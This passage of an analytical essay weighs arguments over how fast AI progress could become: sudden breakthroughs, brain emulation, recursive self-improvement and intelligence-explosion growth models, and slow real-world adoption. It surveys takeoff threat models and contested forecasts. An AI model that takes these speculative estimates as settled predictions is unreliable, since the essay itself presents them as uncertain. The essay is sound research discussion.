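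Byrnes also challenges gradualists to name a missing ingredient that would make progress with the new method slow, because he can't think of one. Without this ingredient, the AI would have to be able to do impressive things but remain below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work.

A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* suggests ordinary engineering as an answer. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. The same comparison weakens the argument from the genome. The human genome corresponds to the program that trains a model, not to the finished model. Both the genome, at under a gigabyte, and the training program are small compared with a finished model, but a small program can still take a long time to get right. Byrnes replies in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*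 (2026) that people exaggerate the long series of small improvements to language models. He thinks the real ones mostly reflect those models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, so an AI that needed little of either would have less to tune.

Other readers of *Foom and Doom 1* question whether there is a breakthrough to find. Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and these perform about as well but not much better. That suggests most of the gains come from scale. Another reader answers that it could equally mean all the alternatives share the same limitation. One commenter, who has built models of older brain regions beneath the cortex, thinks the cortex does much the same thing as a transformer and that language models lack something like those deeper regions. AGI would then be a language model with "extra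 stuff stapled" to it. This possibility deserves more attention than Byrnes gives it, since a missing part that fits existing models could take effect across the whole industry within months.

AI Impacts replies more generally that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps have been rare. To be convinced, it would want strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even for an invention, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes offers some evidence for the first and a few anecdotes for the second.

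### Copying a brain instead of designing a mind

Inventors normally understand a technology a little better each year and build slightly better versions of it, but copying can skip those steps. *Discontinuous paths*, a short post by Grace, gives the example of an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology in a locked store nearby. Our lock-picking tools improve gradually but give us no nanotechnology until the lock opens, when we get all of it.

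Brain emulation could produce general intelligence in one breakthrough. Researchers would scan a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its activity on a computer, without having to understand how it thinks. The emulation might produce only noise until the scans captured the strengths of the connections between neurons, so a slight improvement in scanning might be enough to produce a working mind.

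How suddenly brain emulation would arrive depends on which obstacle is overcome last. If it is computing power, the first emulation will be slow and expensive, and later ones will get cheaper as chips improve. If it is scanning or knowledge of neurons, the necessary computers will already exist, and the first success could lead to millions of copies. Either way, there would probably be some warning, because the same methods should work on a mouse before they work on a person. The warning might still be short if a mouse brain differs from a human one mainly in size.

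Although Hanson was the gradualist in the 2008 debate, he expected emulations to come first. The gradual growth he had in mind was also quite fast. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. Hanson thought many firms would share in this growth as emulations became cheaper, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest.

Being able to make millions of copies of an AGI doesn't by itself create a jump in capability. AI Impacts points out that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but it replaces one that was nearly as good. Copying AGI would change the world at once only if the software it replaced was much worse, and then the jump would already have happened in the quality of the AI.

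Grace found it suspicious that people expect jumps from brain emulation and from designed AI for entirely different reasons. Byrnes's argument partly addresses this concern because his route combines the two. Researchers would work out the brain's main principle, then take the details from what he calls a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers. Pretraining is also a kind of copying, but of people's writing rather than their brains. It has not produced a comparable jump because a language model that imitates people slightly less well is still useful.

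### A threshold for learning anything

A person can get better at operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control with a few hours of practice, using the brain they already have. Byrnes thinks AGI will learn in the same way, so developers won't need a separate project to teach it industrial design or robotics. It may go from knowing nothing about a subject to being an expert within a day. If an AI's ability to learn crosses some threshold, all its other abilities could therefore follow in quick succession.

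Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how a smooth change in one quantity can have a sudden effect. Each neutron in the reactor leads on average to k new ones. When k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out, and each starting neutron produces a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. When k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing. On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago drew out a control rod in small steps until k reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

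Yudkowsky uses a nuclear reactor to explain self-improving AI, but the same arithmetic applies to learning. If each skill an AI acquires lets it learn, on average, slightly less than one more without help, it stops progressing when people stop teaching it. If the average is slightly more than one, the AI keeps learning on its own. This would produce a jump only if human teaching had been the main limit on the AI until then, and if the new skills took little time and few resources to learn.

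The reactor also shows why such a threshold can be foreseen. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of uranium bricks would bring the reactor to the critical point, and anyone measuring the multiplication could see it rising toward 1. An AI close to the threshold should already be learning many things without help, even if it can't yet sustain the process. One of Byrnes's readers hopes that such systems will "learn badly before they learn well". Christiano similarly expects AI to become universal in this sense while it is still too weak to transform the economy, and then to improve gradually.

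Human beings provide some evidence that general intelligence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky himself notes that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, and he prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, rather than that humans are general and chimpanzees are not. AI Impacts argues that "human level" is a broad band that AI will take time to cross, because human skill varies widely and a machine's advantage differs from task to task. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to be nearly identical in some ability that matters for every task.

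### A new idea can take effect slowly

All these arguments assume that AGI needs something new. Even if it does, the breakthrough may take effect gradually. A mature method benefits from years of software tuning, specialised chips and carefully chosen data, so a new method with more potential can easily perform worse at first. Byrnes himself expects his new kind of AI to have trouble attracting money or attention until it can do things that language models can't.

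In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that a new method would probably start where language models stop improving and advance at about the same rate. He thinks companies have no reason to risk a new method while scaling still works. Once it stops working, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have.

Alexander also estimates how long a new idea might take, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If the last advance of a given size was T years ago, there is an even chance of another within T years and a one in four chance within T/3. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance by 2035 and a one in four chance by 2029. The rule ignores everything specific to AI, and Alexander treats it as a rough upper bound on the wait. By this estimate, the need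 for a breakthrough is a poor reason to expect a long delay before AGI, but the estimate doesn't show how sudden the breakthrough's effects would be.

Training efficiency improved by an estimated 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed key innovations from small models one at a time to measure their contributions, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. According to MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. Tests of those methods on a small computer would have shown little benefit.

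A new method might be twice as efficient as its rival in a small experiment, with an advantage that doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In a training run a million times larger, it would be 128 times as efficient. When the compute behind the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, that advantage would have taken ten years to emerge. A company that already owns enough chips could get all of it in its first full-sized run. Alexander acknowledges this, writing that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that "we've already scaled up".

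A new method is most likely to have a sudden effect if its advantage grows with compute and that compute is already available. A sudden effect would be more likely still if the method could use existing models and data, because it wouldn't have to catch up first. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats methods whose advantage grows with compute as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future.

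Even so, one idea would have to produce a very large gain to equal many years of progress. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so the 128-fold gain in the example equals only about two years of progress, and ten years would take a gain of ten billion. Byrnes's estimate implies a jump closer to that size. If training compute has kept growing at its usual pace, it has risen roughly 200-fold since 2022, so an AI that needed a thousandth of the 2022 amount would need about 200,000 times less than today's models. That reduction equals about five years of progress even if the new AI were no more capable than today's models, and Byrnes expects it to be far more capable.

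### The success of language models

Yudkowsky thought the early language models supported his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to need many specialised systems and large stores of knowledge, but a single general method, given enough data, learned to do a bit of everything. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had gone further in his direction than he had predicted. He also described these models as collections of shallow patterns, with the deeper kind of intelligence still to be found. Christiano answered that forecasts for 2015 to 2020 based on Yudkowsky's views had been much more wrong than right.

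Events since then have weakened the case for a sudden breakthrough. Yudkowsky had expected real AI to come from a small group, but the most general systems so far have come from a very large industry. As gradualists predicted, these systems were also useful and widely sold long before anyone could plausibly call them AGI.

Most of this doesn't count against Byrnes's version, because he expected language models to become cheaper, better and more widespread. He regards them as an expensive substitute for general intelligence, one that works by imitation and is naturally limited to existing human knowledge. One of his readers objected in 2025 that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers might take models past that limit. For example, developers can reward a model for a correct proof that no human has written by using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of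 a proof. The limit could still exist in work where nobody can check the answer, and current models have a much poorer record there.

The sudden view is also difficult to refute. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, its defenders can say that the decisive idea is still to come. They complain that the gradual view has a similar problem, because almost any history looks gradual if one is free enough to choose the measure afterwards. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, shocked almost everyone outside the company, yet one can draw a smooth curve through its ratings by counting only the versions DeepMind tested internally.

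Byrnes's view can be tested. He doesn't expect a language model ever to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, even if developers train it further or add other software. If one does, his main premise is wrong. If language models stall well short of that while spending on them keeps rising, the case for a missing idea becomes much stronger, although the idea could still take years to have its full effect.

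## The case that gradual progress will become very fast once AI does AI research

AI progress could also become very fast without anyone finding a missing idea. On this middle view, existing systems improve step by step until they can do much of the work of AI researchers. They then help build better systems, which do the next round of research faster. No model is far ahead of the one before it, but each improvement takes less time than the last. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. It might cause a rapid rise in capability, known as an intelligence explosion.

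### Good's argument and its gap

The mathematician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", which could then design better ones still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

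That word is too strong, because a feedback loop can exist and still be weak. The forum post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets, then spends $5 million on research that makes the process 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, and the savings can't fund a growing series of improvements. Similarly, teachers train the next generation of teachers, but teaching hasn't improved explosively.

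*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Good's argument as an example of the view that full automation is enough for an explosion. In the paper's models, automated research can still slow down if new ideas become hard enough to find or a necessary input runs short.

Good also assumed more than the argument needs, because the machine only has to be good at AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI may well automate this work before most other kinds. It takes place mainly on computers, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have more data on their own work than on anyone else's. The loop could therefore begin before AGI exists, and could produce it.

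### Three loops with different delays

AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chips or more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, treats these as separate feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, the training data and the ways of using a finished model. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

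| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates with this loop alone | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy available on Earth |

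The software loop would be the fastest because a company can run better software on the chips it already has. Some improvements, such as further training of a finished model, take only days or weeks. Software research would probably also be the first to be fully automated, because chip design and manufacturing are harder to automate. Chip designers rely on knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices, and they must test their designs physically. Chip factories need advanced robots, which have been slow to develop.

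AI research that improves AI software is the fastest feedback loop, but also the least likely to keep accelerating. Doubling the research effort may not double the number of discoveries, because each discovery has to be new. By contrast, if robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can produce twice as much, and any improvement in their design increases output further.

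The loops can also combine. Davidson and his co-authors estimate about a 75 percent chance that the software and chip technology loops together would produce accelerating progress, and a 90 percent chance that all three would. These rough judgments from March 2025 don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. In one of their scenarios, the software and chip technology loops are too weak, so progress continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until automated factories slowly make it much faster.

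### The growth equation

Whether a loop accelerates depends on a contest between more researchers and harder problems. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work. Let S be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = k × S^a × A^(−b)

Here k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If a is lower, some of their effort is wasted because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. The economist Charles Jones introduced this form of equation in 1995 to explain economic growth.

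As long as people do the research, S depends on how many of them companies can hire. Once AIs do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. S is then proportional to A. If we substitute A for S and absorb the constant into k, we get:

growth rate of A = k × A^(a−b)

If a is greater than b, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, it stays constant, and if a is smaller, it falls. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

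| a − b | Length of the next three doublings, in months | Time to improve about 1,000-fold | Time to improve about a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 20 years | 101 years |

In the first case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 93 months. In the last case, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. All three cases look much the same for the first two years, but a small difference in the exponents eventually determines whether a millionfold gain comes within a decade or takes a century.

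Past growth rates can help estimate which case applies. If software has improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, the extra researchers must have exactly offset the rising difficulty. According to the equation, this happens when A grows a/b times as fast as S. So if software efficiency has doubled twice for every doubling in research effort, a/b is 2, and progress should accelerate once AI does all the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown.

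Chan and colleagues use later estimates of a/b by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. On average, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times faster than at the start, so a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

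These estimates slightly favour acceleration. For two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval includes values of a/b below 1, and a loop with such a value would fade. An average a of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas economists usually assume that researchers get in each other's way. One possible explanation is that computing power was growing at the same time, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge could make a/b look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which could make a/b look too low.

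### Why real progress can't reach infinity

A curve that reaches infinity in 93 months can't describe the whole future of software, because at some point the software will be as efficient as it can be, or some physical limit will slow it down. The curve can still be useful before then. In the example where a − b is 0.2, the trillionfold limit in Forethought's estimate is about 40 doublings away. If nothing slowed progress on the way, software would reach that limit only about 11 days before the curve reaches infinity.

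But the last of those 40 doublings would take less than two days. AIs would have to find, test and deploy an improvement in that time, but training a new model now takes about three months. Some research also has to happen in order. Ten week-long experiments that each depend on the previous result take ten weeks, no matter how many researchers are available. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this problem for the simple growth equation, which puts no limit on how fast research can go with a large enough workforce.

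In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the loop to a microphone placed near its own speaker. The sound gets louder in steps, because each increase has to travel from the speaker back to the microphone. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. In AI research, each step can last months or years. Ord calls the time taken by one trip round the loop the "generation time".

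Suppose an AI system has a score of 1, and each pass through the loop adds the square of the current score. If each pass takes a year, the score rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the score is always finite. If the same rule operated continuously, as the growth equation assumes, the score would reach infinity after exactly one year, by which time the score in the yearly version has only doubled.

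Ord proves that growth in steps can reach infinity by a particular date only if the generation time, which is how long each trip takes, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If successive trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time still grows without limit, so there is no such date. But if the first trip takes a year and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. Adding a single point on each trip would then be enough to reach infinity, since there would be infinitely many trips.

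The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this second kind in 1985, in which AIs take over the research that doubles computer speeds. Each doubling makes the AI researchers run twice as fast, so if the first takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Continued indefinitely, the doublings would all fit into four years. The model assumes that faster thinking speeds up every part of the work, including building the chips.

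Economists' models usually go straight from exponential growth to a singularity, a point where the curve becomes infinite. Ord shows that there is a class of growth in between. For example, a quantity that squares itself every year grows from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. It eventually overtakes any exponential curve but never becomes infinite. Continuous models need a rather special equation to produce this kind of growth, but when the loop has steps that can't become arbitrarily short, we should expect it whenever growth accelerates without end.

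Ord thinks the generation time probably has a lower limit, and describes how an explosion might then unfold. AI first improves exponentially at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time reaches its limit, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, and eventually levels off. Progress could still be fast and unsafe without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

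### More researchers or better ones

In the growth equation, better software counts as more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion word fragments a day, and that models use about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

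Ord calls this kind of growth a labour explosion, because the AIs become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if greater numbers can make up for lower intelligence, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT model. That seems wrong, because a thousand students might write a lot of useful code without any of them having Radford's idea.

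The paper therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Greater efficiency makes the automated workforce larger, while greater capability lets it take on work that only people could do before.

This objection could make an explosion less or more likely. If software improvements mostly make existing AIs cheaper, the loop may produce millions of mediocre researchers who can't find the ideas needed for further progress. But if the improvements make AIs more intelligent, one better researcher may be worth more than any number of weaker ones. Chan and colleagues note that the loop would then be underestimated by the usual assumption that research effort rises only in proportion to capability. Historical data on training efficiency can't easily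 show which kind of improvement to expect, because a method that halves the cost of training a model can be used to train the same model more cheaply or to train a better one.

### How weak loops can combine

Other feedback loops can help the software loop sustain an explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one area of research makes research in other areas more productive. Better software, for example, helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates an economic loop. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

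Cunningham and colleagues, whose models build on this work, show how to calculate the combined strength of the loops. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, then add the results. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1 percent increase in one quantity raises another by 0.5 percent. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the yearly amount of further improvement by more than 1 percent.

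Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of discovering new ones by 0.3 percent. It also raises AI capability by 0.8 percent, and each 1 percent of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.75 percent, so this loop adds 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Adding the direct effect gives a total of 0.9, and growth gradually slows. If better AI also earns money that pays for more research, and this adds another 0.2, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates, though none of the loops could have done this alone. The earlier growth equation is a special case in which the direct effect is 1 − b and the loop through AI researchers adds a, so the total is above 1 exactly when a is greater than b.

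In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, along with 5 percent of work in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. The six-year figure assumes full automation of software research and doesn't predict when that will happen. AI also can't literally become infinite in six years, for the reasons Ord gives. The simulation is more useful for showing that a small amount of automation elsewhere can make a large difference. According to Chan and colleagues, there are no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

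*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the self-improvement loop with the rate at which research gets harder. The ratio between them must exceed 1 for the process to sustain itself, like the multiplication number in Fermi's reactor. If companies share their improvements, the ratio can exceed 1 for the industry as a whole even when it is below 1 for every company. It also needn't cross 1 at any particular level of AI capability, so human-level AI is not a special threshold in the model. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, though it was getting stronger.

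Several of these works share authors. Davidson contributed to the Forethought studies of the three loops and of software research, to the economic model, and to the paper by Chan and colleagues. The agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

### Thorstad's objection

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the most thorough philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its growth would keep accelerating until it was far beyond that level. Most advocates of the hypothesis expect machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a model by Nick Bostrom that Thorstad criticises, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by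 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence.

Accelerating growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. The model fitted past data well but predicted poorly because the conditions behind the growth changed.

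Thorstad's most important reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Computer chips are a closer comparison. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years (Moore's law), but the productivity of the industry's research fell eighteenfold.

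This shows that research got harder, but a feedback loop could still have accelerated. At one doubling every two years, chips improved by more than 21 doublings in those 43 years. To keep up that pace while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort had to rise about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Chips improved by about five doublings for every doubling of effort, and under the growth equation, a loop with that ratio would accelerate strongly. Forethought's estimate for computing power per dollar is also about five. The chip industry spent much of the money on equipment, which AI researchers alone can't replace, so the ratio for researchers' work alone would be lower. Davidson and his co-authors still expect it to be above one.

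Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. The steps that AI can't speed up end up limiting the whole process, like the worker's last hour in a ten-hour job. Defenders of the loop can answer that AI may automate those steps too, but they have to show that it will do so quickly enough. Computing power for experiments may be the hardest bottleneck to remove, because better ideas don't automatically provide more chips.

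Thorstad's objection about measuring intelligence is weaker. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in measures such as Elo, the rating system for chess players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so steady growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Ord uses this example to show that the same progress can look linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another. Neither scale measures how much better an AI becomes at AI research, which is what matters for the loop.

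The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligence would proportionately increase the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he cited Alan Turing, who helped bring about the computer with abilities not so far above average. Thorstad replies that this one case, from the earliest days of computing when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that large returns will continue through many rounds of improvement.

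Modern estimates of a/b are much better evidence than one anecdote, but they have the same limitation. The 17-month calculation assumes that the ratio holds while software becomes about 500 times more efficient. Training efficiency has improved by more than that since 2012, so the assumption isn't far-fetched, but most of those gains came while computing power was growing rapidly, and nobody has observed what happens when software improves that much on a fixed stock of chips. Ord agrees with Thorstad that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. Genewein and colleagues likewise accept that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption. They expect some obstacle to make growth level off long before it reaches infinity, but think nobody knows at what level.

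How much diminishing returns matter depends on how far the loop has to go. Thorstad himself says they may not be a serious problem for research that goes only a little beyond what is already known. If AI is close to human level when the loop starts, even a short burst of progress could take it to AGI. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows down after a thousandfold gain. That equals about three years of progress at the recent tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, and it might happen much faster. Even if Thorstad is right about the singularity, people could still have much less time to adjust than past trends suggest.

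## The case that the gradual path will take decades

A self-improvement loop would run inside a few AI companies, on computers they control. Most of the world's work happens elsewhere, in hospitals, warehouses and offices that change slowly. People who expect general automation to take decades usually expect AI progress to continue. Some think AGI is far off, while others think it will take a long time to have much effect, whenever it arrives.

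The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument that AI's effects will come slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main comparison is with electricity, which took decades to transform society, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Wide use may also require companies, laws and social norms to change. Narayanan uses programming as an example in his slides for a World Bank conference, which are also called *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model is the invention and a code editor with AI built in is the product. Early users create simple apps with it, and much later everyone might have software tailored to their own needs.

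Each stage has a maximum speed. AlphaZero mastered chess in only a few hours because losing a game against itself did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let them handle more realistic conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely expand the tests much from one round to the next.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, people also hesitate to use complicated models. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.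 One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing came partly from what doctors already knew.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but argue that this would not suddenly transform the economy, because the other stages would still take time. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is a reason to change one's mind about their view. Most of their case is therefore about the effects of AGI and is compatible with any path to it.

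They do make two arguments about AGI itself. One is that AI researchers concentrate on popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers, so much more AI research may not bring many new methods. The other is that the goal keeps moving if AGI means AI that can do all economically valuable work. Once machines do a task cheaply, it loses much of its economic value, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. This second argument fails if the definition fixes the list of tasks in advance.

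### How a capable model meets a slow company

Suppose an insurer wants AI to handle car claims, and a model can already read a claim and draft a decision. Someone still has to connect the model to the insurer's records and payment system and control what it can do there. This work can be most of the engineering. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the software around the AI models that recommend posts on social media can run to about a million lines of code.

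The model also lacks knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which garages inflate their bills and which customers need a phone call. It would have to learn this on the job, as experienced clerks did, and what it learned at one insurer might be of little use at another. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy also make it harder to pool the lessons.

The insurer is also liable if the AI wrongly rejects a claim, so it has a clerk check every decision. Suppose a claim used to take a clerk 60 minutes, including 40 for reading and drafting. The AI does that part in seconds, but checking its work takes 25 minutes. Each claim now takes 45 minutes, so a clerk can handle a third more claims.

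The large gain comes when the insurer reorganises the work. If it lets the AI settle small claims alone, and these are 70 percent of the total, clerks spend an average of 13.5 minutes per claim. Each clerk then handles more than four times as many claims as before AI, using the same model that earlier raised output by a third. But the insurer needs a long record of good decisions by the AI before it can take that risk, and may also need new contracts, new jobs for its clerks and a regulator's consent.

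Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Electric power did little for a factory that kept its old layout. Productivity rose once owners rearranged their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment.

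Some changes are beyond the power of any one company. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation or other outside constraints hold up the slow ones.

These delays don't protect people from misuse. In a May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. AI could therefore cause serious harm long before it changes most jobs.

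### What the adoption figures show

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports Census Bureau data showing that 25.0 percent of American workplaces now use AI, up 0.4 percentage points. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Adoption is gradual, but it is 2.3 points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so these figures cannot be compared directly with older ones.

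*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports a much higher figure, with nearly nine in ten respondents working for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one part of the business. The Census Bureau's figure is a share of all workplaces, most of which are small, whereas more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue.

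In the same survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share has hardly changed in a year, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale rose from 38 to 44 percent. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, but only 14 percent now report that it did.

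Reorganisation may explain part of the gap. Only 6 percent of respondents said that AI contributed at least 5 percent of operating profit and had brought significant value. Nearly three quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the insurance example but is weak evidence, because the group has only 92 people, they are judging their own companies, and well-run companies may be better at both reorganising and making money.

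The number of people who use AI can also give an exaggerated idea of how much they use it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. If AI makes those hours 25 percent more productive, productivity across all work rises by only about 0.1 to 0.9 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. These figures are dated, and use has grown since, but they show that people don't necessarily use a capability once they have access to it.

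### Why automating research may not be enough

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AGI itself will take decades. Both worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil estimated that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. Besiroglu expected this about five years sooner.

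They began by counting the major abilities AI had gained. They estimated that the compute used to train the largest models had grown nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in a little over a decade. In that time AI had mastered complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning and programming. That is about one ability every three years, or one for each thousandfold increase in compute. Besiroglu suggested that AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently and fully understand images and sound. But he thought compute could grow by only another three or four orders of magnitude before AI took a sizeable share of world output.

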